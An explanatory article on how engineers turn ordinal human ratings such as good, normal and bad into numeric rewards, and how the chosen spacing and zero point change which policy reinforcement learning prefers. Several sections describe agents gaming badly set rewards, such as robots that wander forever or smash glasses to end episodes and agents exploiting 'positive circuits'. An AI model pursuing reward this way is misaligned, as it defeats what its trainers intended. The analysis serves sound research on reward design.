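# Turning ordinal human ratings into numeric rewards, and how the chosen numbers shape learned behaviour

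## From labels to rewards: the steps and the terms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Engineers use it when people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write a formula for it. The method was developed on control problems, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) recounts that it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. In many versions, people choose which of two outputs they prefer. In others, they rate one output at a time by picking from a short ordered list of words. The training algorithm needs a number for each output, so someone has to decide what number to give each word.

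Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and the chatbot writes three replies. A rater marks one good, one normal and one bad. An engineer replaces the words with numbers: 1 for good, 0 for normal, -1 for bad. A neural network learns from many such examples to predict the number a new reply would get. The chatbot then writes new replies, the network scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last stage similarly for ChatGPT.

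Replacing the words with numbers takes one line of code, but that line adds information. The rater said that normal is better than bad and worse than good, but not by how much. By writing 1, 0 and -1, the engineer asserts that the improvement from bad to normal is as large as the improvement from normal to good, and that a normal reply deserves neither reward nor penalty. A colleague who thinks a bad reply hurts more than a good one helps could have written 1, 0 and -3 for the same ratings, and nothing in the ratings shows which engineer is right.

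The rater's word is an *ordinal rating*, a label from an ordered list with no stated distance between neighbouring labels. The numbers the engineer assigns to the labels are a *coding*. A coding is usually written with the best label's number first, so the engineer's is (1, 0, -1) and the colleague's is (1, 0, -3).

### What an order permits

The standard terms for this difference between order and distance come from psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had disagreed for seven years over whether human sensation can be measured. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in what changes can be made to the numbers without losing the information they carry.

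On a *nominal* scale the numbers are only names, like those on football players' shirts, and any renumbering is allowed as long as no two classes share a number. On an *ordinal* scale the numbers record an order, as in the hardness scale for minerals, and any change that keeps the order is allowed. The codings (1, 0, -1), (1, 0, -3) and (100, 3, 2) therefore record good, normal and bad equally well. On an *interval* scale equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. The only changes allowed are multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding another constant, x' = ax + b, as when converting Centigrade to Fahrenheit. A *ratio* scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so only the multiplication is allowed.

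Stevens used these changes to decide which statistics are permissible on a scale. A statistic is permissible if it still picks out the same case after every harmless change. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains the rule with lengths, which can be recorded in inches or centimetres, so a conclusion should not depend on which unit is used. The median and percentiles meet this condition on an ordinal scale. The mean and standard deviation need at least an interval scale because they depend on distances.

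The average of ordinal ratings depends partly on what the raters thought and partly on the numbers the engineer chose, so changing those numbers can reverse a comparison. Suppose chatbot A gets ten ratings of normal, and chatbot B gets six of good and four of bad. If good, normal and bad are coded as 1, 0 and -1, A averages 0 and B averages 0.2, so B ranks higher. If bad is coded as -3 instead, A still averages 0 but B falls to -0.6, so A ranks higher, even though the ratings are the same. The median is normal for A and good for B under both codings.

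Stevens did not want to ban such averages. He granted that they often lead to useful results, but said they are in error to the extent that the true intervals between labels are unequal. Some statisticians think even this gives his scheme too much authority. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object in particular to statistical software that uses Stevens's scale types as a guide, because this ignores criticisms as old as the scheme. For rewards, the dispute over what a careful analyst may do does not matter much. The useful part of Stevens's work is the test of changing the coding while keeping the order, then checking whether anything downstream changes.

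### Policy, reward, return and reward model

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose what to do in each situation. A robot's policy turns the positions and speeds of its joints into motor commands. A chatbot's policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. A *reward* is a single number that represents how desirable one action or output is.

Many tasks take multiple steps, with a reward at each. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less through *discounting*, which multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

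return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If a rater marks a robot's three successive movements good, normal and bad, the coding (1, 0, -1) with γ = 0.9 gives a return of 1 + 0 - 0.81 = 0.19. The same ratings in the opposite order give a return of -1 + 0 + 0.81 = -0.19. Some applications skip discounting, which is the same as setting γ to 1. A chatbot that gets one reward for one complete reply has a single-step episode, so its return is that reward.

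Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest *expected* return, which is the mean return over everything the policy might do and everything that might happen next, weighted by probability. Stevens reserved means for interval scales, so an engineer who uses coded ratings as rewards is treating an ordinal scale as an interval one. Training then trades off outcomes according to the distances between the numeric codes.

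The remaining term is *reward model*, a network that engineers train on the outputs people rated so that it can predict the rewards of the others. They need one because a chatbot in training writes far more replies than anyone could read. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) warn in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that the resulting system is only as reliable as its reward model. A reward model can also be useful without further training of the policy. Lightman and colleagues used theirs to pick the best of many candidate solutions to a mathematics problem, where only the ranking of the final scores matters. When the policy is trained further, it learns from the reward model's predictions rather than directly from the engineer's numbers, and the training algorithm often shifts or rescales those predictions first.

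### Codings in use

Practitioners routinely assign numbers to ordered labels, often without saying so. Lightman and colleagues had people label individual steps of AI-written solutions as positive, neutral or negative, and their dataset, PRM800K, stores about 800,000 of these labels as 1, 0 and -1. They allowed the neutral label so that they could decide later how to treat it. The convention has since spread to annotation software. *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, a documentation page for the tool Potato, shows step labels exported as 1, 0 or -1 in a field named "reward", so a person who trains a model on the file may never notice that someone chose these numbers.

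*VersaPRM* (2025) uses a similar scale but has a language model rate the steps, given definitions of GOOD, OK and BAD. The paper assigns 1 to every step before the first error and -1 to the error itself. GOOD and OK steps therefore receive the same reward, so the coding amounts to (1, 1, -1).

The rating scale most people have used is thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI added these ratings as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but its account of the update does not give the number assigned to each rating.

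Longer scales are also common. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets score chatbot replies from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) call these "ordinal scores" but treat them as evenly spaced numbers. They report a mean helpfulness of 2.87 and train the reward model to predict the scores by minimising squared error. Their measure of agreement between raters also depends on even spacing. They chose one that penalises a disagreement between 0 and 4 much more than one between 0 and 1, because the scores are ordinal. The order justifies a larger penalty, but the measure uses squared distances, so the penalty is sixteen times as large, and that ratio is justified only if all the steps are equal.

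One could answer, as Stevens did, that the practice works. A reward model that Wang and colleagues trained this way ranked first on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, in June 2024. This is decent evidence that equal steps are a usable default, but only weak evidence that they are the right steps. RewardBench checks only whether the better of two replies gets the higher score, so a reward model could pass even if the distances between its scores were badly wrong.

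In the last case, from robotics, *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) numbers the ratings of a robot's behaviour 0 for bad, 1 for neutral and 2 for good. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses the same numbers. In both methods the numbers identify ordered classes and never serve as rewards. White and colleagues also explain why one would collect ratings even though comparisons are easy to give. Someone comparing two poor performances can say that one is better or that they are equal, but needs ratings to say that both are bad.

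### Spacing and the zero point

The *spacing* of a coding is how the distance from bad to normal compares with the distance from normal to good. Its *zero point* is where the number 0 falls among the labels, which determines which labels give a positive, negative or zero reward.

For three labels a single number captures the spacing. The *middle position*, m, is the fraction of the way from bad to good at which normal sits:

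m = (normal - bad) / (good - bad)

For (1, 0, -1) this gives (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5, so normal is halfway between the lowest and highest rewards. The coding (2, 1, 0) also gives (1 - 0) / (2 - 0) = 0.5, while (1, 0, -3) gives 0.75 and (3, 0, -1) gives 0.25.

| Coding (good, normal, bad) | Good minus normal | Normal minus bad | m | Reward for normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, -1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
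| (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0, -3) | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| (3, 0, -1) | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The higher m is, the closer normal is in value to good, and the more of the possible gain comes from avoiding bad rather than from reaching good. The *VersaPRM* coding is the extreme case, with m = 1, so normal is worth as much as good.

Adding a constant to all three numbers does not change m, because the constant cancels in each difference. Multiplying them all by a positive constant does not change it either, because the constant cancels in the ratio. An interval scale allows exactly these changes, so two codings with the same m are the same interval scale in different units, like the two temperature scales. Longer scales need one such position for each label between the extremes. For the HelpSteer scores from 0 to 4, these positions are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A scale of two labels, such as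 the thumbs, has no label in between and therefore no spacing to choose. If someone also gives a number to the replies that nobody rated, those replies become a middle label, and m has to be chosen again.

Giving neutral steps a value of 0.5 assumes that they belong halfway up the scale, which could be too high or too low. In the main text of the PRM800K paper, Lightman and colleagues say that a neutral step may be subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor suggestion. Their summary of the labelling instructions instead describes a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but making no progress towards the solution. A misleading step plausibly belongs near the bottom of the scale, and one that only fails to make progress belongs near the top.

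The rewards (1, 0, -1) and (2, 1, 0) have the same spacing but different zero points. Under (2, 1, 0), a normal output earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. Stevens regarded the zero of an interval scale as a convention. In the ideal case, this also holds for a chatbot that writes one reply per prompt, because adding 1 to every reward raises every policy's expected return by 1 and leaves the best policy unchanged. The zero matters for a robot that can make its episode longer or shorter, because each additional normal step adds to the return under (2, 1, 0) but adds nothing under (1, 0, -1). Whether the zero is only a convention therefore depends on the task, not on the rater, who only gave the label "normal".

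A reward of zero is different from a missing rating. Potato's export format records 0 for a step that someone marked neutral and an empty value for a step that nobody marked, so a trainer can drop the unrated steps. A pipeline that fills the empty values with zeros treats every unrated step as normal under the coding (1, 0, -1) and as bad under (2, 1, 0).

The overall size of the three numbers matters only when the training objective includes another term besides the coded rating, such as a second reward or a penalty for changing the model too much. The codings (10, 0, -10) and (1, 0, -1) have the same m and the same label at zero, so they favour the same policy if the coded rating is the only term in the objective.

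## Spacing: how much better good is than normal

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best, because it multiplies every policy's expected return by that number. Adding a constant to all three codes also leaves the best policy unchanged in a single choice, where each option ends in exactly one label, but it can change the best policy when a policy can affect how long a task lasts.

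Shifting and rescaling the three numbers doesn't affect a single choice, so any coding can be written as (1, m, 0), and only the middle position m is left to decide. For example, (1, 0, -3) becomes (1, 0.75, 0).

### A sure normal against a gamble

Suppose one option always gives a normal output, while another gives a good output with probability p and a bad one otherwise. In the units (1, m, 0) for good, normal and bad, the first option earns m and the second earns p on average. The gamble therefore has the higher expected reward exactly when its chance of success, p, is above m.

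In the wine stain example, the chatbot can tell the user to blot the carpet and call a cleaner, which a rater would mark normal, or it can recommend a home remedy that removes the stain from most carpets and ruins the rest. If the remedy works 60% of the time, its average reward is higher than that of the cautious advice under (1, 0, -1), where m is 0.5, and lower under (1, 0, -3), where m is 0.75. The ranking of chatbots A and B reversed earlier for the same reason, since A was always normal and B was good six times in ten.

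An engineer who scores bad replies -3 probably has in mind that they do real harm, and may not be thinking about risk. But if good, OK and bad replies are scored (1, 0, -3), gambling on a good reply has a higher expected reward than a sure OK only if the gamble succeeds more than three times in four. Under (3, 0, -1), it only has to succeed more than one time in four. *VersaPRM* uses (1, 1, -1), which scores good and OK the same, so no gamble with any chance of failure beats a sure OK.

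### The same order, opposite policies

Tasks with many steps work the same way, though the gamble is harder to see. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) gives a two-state example. In state 1, a safe action earns a small reward and keeps the system there. A risky action earns a big reward but has an even chance of sending the system to state 2, where the only available action earns nothing and leads back to state 1. The big, small and zero rewards correspond to good, normal and bad, and the discount factor is 0.5.

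A policy that always plays safe collects the small reward S at every step, which comes to S(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 2S. For a policy that always takes the risk, call the big reward B and the expected return from state 1 V. After the first step the system is back in state 1 half the time, with V still to come. The other half of the time it is in state 2, which earns nothing now and leads to V one step later, so it is worth 0.5V. Hence

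V = B + 0.5 × (0.5 × V + 0.5 × 0.5V) = B + 0.375V

and V = 1.6B. If the rewards are (2, 1, 0), the risky policy earns 3.2 and the safe one 2. If they are (10, 9, 0), the risky policy earns 16 and the safe one 18. Both codings put the rewards in the same order, yet the best policy is different.

Where the switch happens depends on how much discounted time each policy spends on each reward. This time totals 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 for any policy. The safe policy spends all of it on the small reward, while the risky one spends 1.6 on the big reward and 0.4 on nothing. If the big reward is worth 1, the small one m and nothing 0, the safe policy earns 2m and the risky one 1.6, so the switch happens at m = 0.8. Dividing the times by 2 makes the risky policy equivalent to a gamble with p = 0.8, so the rule for a single choice applies unchanged.

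| Coding (good, normal, bad) | m | Return of risky policy | Return of safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2 |
| (1, 0, -1) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| (1, 0, -3) | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (10, 8, 0) | 0.8 | 16 | 16 |
| (10, 9, 0) | 0.9 | 16 | 18 |

The first two rows differ by a constant, and the risky policy leads by 1.2 in both. The constant does not affect the comparison here because the task never ends, so every policy receives it equally often.

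The value 0.8 depends on the task, including its discount factor. For a general discount factor γ, the preferred policy switches at m = 1 / (1 + γ/2). With γ = 0.9, that is about 0.69, because the wasted step in state 2 comes after the big reward that caused it, and a higher γ gives later steps more weight. The coding (1, 0, -3), with m = 0.75, therefore favours the risky policy when γ is 0.5 and the safe policy when γ is 0.9. An engineer who changes the discount factor to improve training can reverse which policy a coding favours.

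### When the order is enough

These problems don't arise when there are only two levels of reward, 0 and some other number r. Weng's Proposition 1 shows that replacing r by any r′ of the same sign leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof uses the scaling argument again, since multiplying every reward by the positive number r′/r turns r into r′ and leaves 0 unchanged. For example, a system that earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise should behave exactly like one that earns 500 for reaching it and 0 otherwise.

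With a third level, there are two non-zero rewards. The order of the ratings doesn't determine the ratio between them, and multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change it. For example, multiplying (2, 1, 0) by 5 gives (10, 5, 0), but no multiplier gives (10, 9, 0).

Even with three labels, some choices come out the same whatever m is. Since a good output earns 1 and a normal one earns m, the expected reward of any option is

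(1 - m) × P(good) + m × P(normal or better)

where P stands for probability. The formula is a weighted average of two chances, that of reaching good and that of avoiding bad, and m sets the weights. If one option has the better chance on both counts, it wins for every m between 0 and 1. If it is ahead on one and behind on the other, some values of m favour it and others favour its rival.

Statisticians call being at least as good on every such count *first-order stochastic dominance*. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) defines it for any ordered scale as being at least as likely, for every level, to reach that level or a better one. Suppose a chatbot's old version gives 40% good, 40% normal and 20% bad replies, and its new version gives 50% good, 40% normal and 10% bad. The new version gives more good replies (50% against 40%) and more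 that are at least normal (90% against 80%), so no rater who accepts the order of the labels could prefer the old one.

Weng points out that this test leaves many pairs unranked, including the one in his own example. The risky policy earns a big reward 80% of the time and the safe policy never does, but the safe policy always earns at least a small reward, while the risky one does so only 80% of the time. If one version of a chatbot gives more good replies and fewer bad ones than another, the engineer's numbers hardly affect which version wins. They matter when a chatbot can give more good replies only by also giving more bad ones, as with bolder advice or longer answers on subjects the model has only partly learned.

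### Asking for m

If the ratings do not contain m, it has to come from somewhere else. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) explain in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, we can know that someone prefers x to y and y to z without knowing whether they prefer y to a coin toss between x and z. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied this missing information by asking for preferences between *lotteries*, options that give each outcome with a stated probability.

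Their theorem has four conditions. *Completeness* means that a person can compare any two lotteries. *Transitivity* means that someone who likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N. *Independence* means that mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them. *Continuity* means that if M lies between L and N in preference, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if numbers can be assigned to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. These numbers are unique up to multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant, which are the changes Stevens allowed on an interval scale. If a rater meets the conditions, an engineer can therefore find the relative distances between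 the labels by asking about the rater's preferences between lotteries.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show how to construct the numbers. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. By continuity, there is some probability p at which a gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle outcome, and the middle outcome gets the number p. Decision analysts find p with a question called the *standard gamble*. An interviewer offers the rater either a sure normal reply or a gamble that gives a good reply with probability p and a bad one otherwise, then varies p until the rater has no preference. A rater who refuses the gamble at 70%, takes it at 90% and has no preference at 80% has m = 0.8, and the coding (1, 0, -4) has the same spacing. Longer scales need one such question for each label between the extremes. Using the HelpSteer scores from 0 to 4 as rewards assumes that the answers for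 scores 1, 2 and 3 would be 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

A rater's answer to the gamble may not match their sense of quality. Someone who regards a normal reply as halfway between bad and good might still answer 0.8 because they dislike gambling. For setting rewards, 0.8 is the right number, because a system that maximises expected return chooses between probabilities of outcomes, and the rater makes the same kind of choice in the gamble.

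One can also work backwards from existing rewards to the risk they treat as acceptable. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) do this for self-driving cars, with a crash as the bad outcome, staying idle as the middle one and a successful trip as the good one. They find the crash probability at which driving and staying idle earn the same reward on average, then compare it with the risk people find acceptable. If a trip earns 1, staying idle 0 and a crash -10, then m is 10/11, so the best policy is to set off whenever the chance of a crash is below one in eleven. This comparison is the third of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. They reviewed 19 publications and report that most of the reward functions, and often all of them, fail the first three checks.

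### Raters without a stable answer

The theorem applies only to people whose preferences meet its conditions, and real raters' preferences may not. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) treats an expert's stated preference as partly random, because experts make mistakes, and notes that the collected preferences can contradict one another. If a rater names 0.6 on Monday and 0.7 on Friday, those answers don't determine a single value of m.

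It would be a mistake to conclude that any number will then do.

The loss from an error in m is never larger than the error itself. Suppose the rater's value is m and the engineer uses m′. The two numbers lead to different choices only when the gamble's p lies between them. By the rater's own valuation, the wrong choice then loses the distance from p to m, which is less than the distance from m′ to m. Even a vague answer from the rater is therefore much better than none. If the rater wavers between 0.6 and 0.7, using m′ = 0.65 loses at most 0.05 of the distance from bad to good in any one choice. If the engineer uses 0.5 without asking, and the rater would have said 0.95, the loss can approach 0.45.

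Wirth and colleagues also warn that small changes in reward can produce very different behaviour. The loss in return can still be small. In Weng's example, moving m from 0.79 to 0.81 replaces a policy that always takes the risk with one that never does. The risky policy's return stays at 1.6, while the safe policy's return rises from 1.58 to 1.62. The two policies are nearly tied according to the labels, but the difference is large for anyone who cares about something the labels leave out, such as how often the system ends up in state 2.

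### Bad outcomes that nothing offsets

Some people would refuse the gamble at every p below 1. They think no chance of a good reply makes up for any chance of a dangerous one, though they would still take a certain good reply over a certain normal one. No value of m fits these preferences. If m is below 1, the gamble has a higher expected reward than the certain normal reply whenever p is between m and 1, yet these people would refuse it. If m equals 1, the gamble has the lower expected reward at every p below 1, but good and normal replies get the same reward even though these people prefer good ones.

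*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) turns this attitude into an axiom called Safety First: any lottery with a positive probability of the unsafe outcome is worse than any lottery without it. The axiom contradicts continuity, since no mixture of good and unsafe is exactly as good as normal. The other three conditions can still hold, and the paper then applies a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner. Expected values still rank the lotteries, but each outcome needs a list of numbers instead of one. The comparison is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary, so later numbers matter only when the earlier ones are tied. With a single intolerable outcome, two numbers are enough: the probability of staying safe, then the expected utility if the unsafe outcome is avoided.

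One example of the difference is planning a path to a target near an unsafe region. Minimising the path's length plus a fixed penalty for risk produces a shortcut through the region, while the lexicographic rule produces the longer path around it.

A large enough penalty can imitate the lexicographic rule in a particular task, and Shakerinava and colleagues grant that ordinary rewards may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Suppose any two available policies either carry the same risk of a bad outcome or differ in that risk by at least one percentage point. With the coding (1, 0, -x), the riskier policy gains at most 1 from extra good outcomes and loses at least 0.01x from extra bad ones, so the safer policy scores higher for any x above 100. If the risks can differ by as little as one in a million, x has to be about a million, and if they can differ by arbitrarily small amounts,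 no finite x is enough.

The lexicographic rule may not be desirable. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals which cannot be traded off may be less common in practice. Two replies to a user will seldom carry exactly the same risk, so the tie-breaking number would rarely be used. A chatbot that followed the rule strictly would give up any amount of helpfulness to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of harm. Weng objects similarly to the version that starts from the top of the scale, where one best reward outweighs a hundred second-best rewards. A high but finite m is probably closer to what most people mean when they call an outcome unacceptable.

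### The price of a death in a simulated cancer trial

Researchers who use reinforcement learning to choose medical treatments must state how much better one outcome is than another. In 2009 Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng did this for monthly chemotherapy doses in *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials*. They trained on 1,000 simulated patients, each treated for six months. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and both a large tumour and high toxicity make death more likely. The rewards included -60 for a death and 15 for a cure, with 5, 0 and -5 for lesser changes. They explained the -60 by noting that survival is the main outcome of interest in most late-stage trials. That is a reason for a large penalty, but not for choosing 60 over 30 or 600.

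If a doctor considers one month by itself, with a cure worth 15, no change worth 0 and a death worth -60, then m = 60/75 = 0.8. A dose that either cures or kills is then better than one that changes nothing as long as the risk of death is below 20%. With a penalty of 30 for death, the limit would be 33%, and with 120 it would be 11%. The full calculation also has to include later months, in which a cured patient faces less danger, but the penalty still determines how heavily the risk of death counts against everything else.

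In simulation, the learned treatment had a cumulative survival probability of about 0.44, against 0.377 for the best constant dose. The treatment policy depended on a penalty that nobody could justify in detail, and Zhao and colleagues did not test how much a different penalty would change it. They wrote that the effect of changing the numbers was unclear and deserved investigation. Fürnkranz and colleagues later called the -60 "rather arbitrary". They also wrote that Zhao and colleagues had noticed a strong influence of such values on the results, which overstates what the original paper says.

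Fürnkranz and colleagues avoided the arbitrary -60 by comparing whole courses of treatment. They ranked survival above death, and between two surviving patients they preferred one course only if it was at least as good on both toxicity and tumour size. The resulting policy had a lower death rate than four constant-dose policies and a random one. They did not compare it with a policy trained using the -60, so the experiment does not show whether that number did any harm.

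Wirth and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the wish to avoid death above all else, which would require an infinitely negative reward. Standard algorithms cannot handle one, so designers choose an arbitrary finite number. This explanation does not quite fit the trial, because every treatment in it carries some risk of death, since an untreated tumour also kills. Avoiding death above all else would therefore just mean choosing the treatment with the highest chance of survival. A reward of -1 for death and 0 for everything else achieves that, and by Weng's proposition -60 would work equally well. The size of the penalty matters because Zhao and colleagues also rewarded smaller tumours and lower toxicity, so they had to decide how much risk of death those benefits were worth.

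Patients may well disagree about such trade-offs. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) describes a method that weighs a treatment's efficacy against its toxicity using each patient's questionnaire answers, which can change from one stage of treatment to the next. The answers yield a weight w between 0 and 1, and the reward is w times the efficacy outcome plus (1 - w) times the toxicity outcome. A patient with w = 0.8 counts efficacy four times as heavily as toxicity, and one with w = 0.5 counts them equally, so the same two treatments can rank differently for each patient.

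## The zero point: whether normal behaviour earns, costs or counts for nothing

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in Weng's endless two-state task, but it can when the agent influences how long a task lasts. An extra 1 per step adds more to the return of a policy that takes a hundred steps than to the return of one that takes six, so a positive constant rewards the agent for taking longer.

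Suppose a robot has to carry a tray of glasses to a table. It can drop the tray at once, which ends the episode with a bad. It can take five normal steps and then set the tray down, which ends the episode with a good. Or it can wander about with the tray for ever, and every step is normal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three returns are:

- drop: bad
- deliver: normal × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁴) + good × 0.9⁵ = 4.10 × normal + 0.59 × good
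- wander: normal × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10 × normal

| Coding (good, normal, bad) | Drop | Deliver | Wander | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0 | 5.28 | 10 | Wander |
| (1, 0, -1) | -1 | 0.59 | 0 | Deliver |
| (0, -1, -2) | -2 | -4.10 | -10 | Drop |

All three codings have m = 0.5 and differ only by a constant, but one produces a robot that never arrives, and another produces a robot that smashes the glasses to finish sooner.

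After an episode ends, the robot receives no more reward, which is equivalent to receiving 0 at every later step. The zero point therefore determines how ending the episode compares with continuing. Under (2, 1, 0), ending is worth the same as behaving badly forever, so the robot does better to keep going. Under (0, -1, -2), it is worth the same as behaving well forever, so the robot does best to end the episode as quickly as possible, even if that means behaving badly.

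The safe range is fairly narrow. If an engineer adds a constant c to all three numbers in (1, 0, -1), normal behaviour earns c, and with a discount factor of 0.9, delivering is best only while c is between about -0.43 and 0.11. The upper limit comes from the last step, where setting the tray down earns 1 + c and wandering on forever earns 10c. With a discount factor of 0.99, wandering earns 100c and the limit drops to about 0.01, so a reward of 0.02 for normal behaviour leaves delivering the best policy at 0.9 but not at 0.99. The lower limit depends on the distance to the table. If the table were twenty normal steps away instead of five, any c below about -0.14 would make dropping the tray the best policy at 0.9.

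### Positive circuits

People who train agents by hand tend to give more positive than negative reward. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, re-examined the feedback of 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. All but one gave more positive reward than negative, and the exception gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave mostly positive reward.

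If most steps earn praise, there is probably some loop of behaviour that brings the agent back to where it started with a positive total reward. Knox and Stone call this a *positive circuit*. Without discounting, repeating the loop forever gives an infinite return, which exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal.

They tested the idea on reward models fitted to feedback from 19 of the car trainers. A learning algorithm maximised each model's predicted reward at a range of discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible driving, and at 0.99, 18 did. The cars that drove worst generally collected the most reward. However, these trainers had taught an agent that looked only at the next reward, so they had never seen a loop and had no reason to correct one.

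A further experiment gave trainers the chance to adapt. Forty-two people recruited online taught a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 cells, using one key worth 1 and another worth -1. Each robot had one of five discount factors from 0 to 1, and success fell steadily as the factor rose. Each group had only seven to ten people, but a gap as large as the one between factors 0 and 1 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Some trainers adapted by punishing more. At 0.99 and above, most punished more than they rewarded, and one in the 0.9 group reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained a positive circuit.

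### Ratings as messages

One explanation is that trainers do not think of their ratings as quantities to be added up. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two accounts of teaching. In the first, a treat is an incentive, and the trainer expects the learner to seek as many treats as possible. In the second, a treat means "that was correct", and the trainer expects the learner to work out the intended behaviour. The accounts differ in how a trainer would teach a dog to walk along a path into a house. A trainer who uses treats as messages will give one for every step in the right direction, but a dog that maximises treats can then keep earning them by walking back and forth on the path.

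In their first experiment, 39 people each rated 24 single steps, each taken by a different virtual dog, on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. For 36 of the 39, the ratings contained at least one positive circuit, judged partly by each person's own view of how a dog would weigh scolding against praise. A six-step detour that went up the path and back through the forbidden flower beds earned 1.20 on average, compared with 1 for the largest single reward. This experiment is the closest to ordinary data labelling, since annotators also judge isolated outputs and rarely see what behaviour the summed rewards will produce.

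People who watched one dog improve gradually reduced their praise as it did. After seven days of perfect behaviour, the average total for the same detour was no longer distinguishable from zero, though people still praised correct steps along the path.

The hardest test for the incentive account was an experiment in which 180 people taught virtual dogs that learned from their ratings. Some dogs maximised the sum of rewards, while others treated each rating as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated ratings as evidence learned to go into the house reliably. The maximisers collected rewards along the path instead. Their teachers could see this, yet they did not reduce the rewards for intermediate steps any more than the other teachers did. It therefore seems unwise to count on raters to correct a bad zero point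 by adjusting their ratings.

### When the trainer gives no rating

Trainers often give no feedback on a step, so designers have to decide how to treat those steps. In the grid experiment, Knox and Stone trained their reward model on every step, using 0 wherever the trainer had pressed no key. For the car models, they used only the steps that had received feedback. When the keys are worth 1 and -1, scoring silence as 0 puts it halfway between praise and blame, whatever the trainer meant by it.

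Trainers mean different things when they give no feedback. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) describes several training strategies. Some trainers mostly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, so their silence suggests a mistake, while others mostly punish mistakes, so their silence suggests that the action was correct.

Suppose one trainer praises 80% of correct steps and scolds 10% of wrong ones, so that silence follows 20% of correct steps and 90% of wrong ones. If correct and wrong steps are equally common, a silent step has a 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) = 18% chance of being correct. For a trainer who praises 10% of correct steps and scolds 80% of wrong ones, the chance is 82%. Coding silence as 0 is therefore too generous to the first trainer's silent steps and too harsh on the second's.

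Loftin and colleagues built algorithms that make this kind of inference. In online studies, these algorithms learned from less feedback than ones that treated ratings as numbers. But the inference needs some estimate of each trainer's habits, which a dataset can't provide if it pools many raters without recording who rated what.

### Discounting heavily

The simplest way to prevent loops is to make the agent short-sighted. With a discount factor of 0, it picks the action with the highest predicted rating and ignores everything afterwards, so the reward it could accumulate in a loop doesn't affect its choice. Designers seem to have arrived at low discount factors without stating the reason. Knox and Stone note that discount factors for programmed rewards are rarely below 0.9, while earlier systems that learned from human reward mostly used 0.7 to 0.9, or 0.

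The drawback of a short-sighted robot is that the trainer has to teach it every step. It learns which way to turn in each cell, but not that the goal is to reach the far corner. To measure this drawback, Knox and Stone needed far-sighted robots that people could train successfully, so they had to get rid of the loops some other way.

### Taking the end out of the task

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), the robot that reaches the goal goes straight back to the start and keeps earning. Finishing no longer cuts off its income. Every policy now runs for the same number of steps, namely for ever, so a constant adds the same amount to each. If the robot with the tray starts again after every delivery or accident, its returns become:

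| Coding (good, normal, bad) | Drop every time | Deliver every time | Wander |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0 | 11.26 | 10 |
| (1, 0, -1) | -10 | 1.26 | 0 |
| (0, -1, -2) | -20 | -8.74 | -10 |

Delivering is now best under all three codings.

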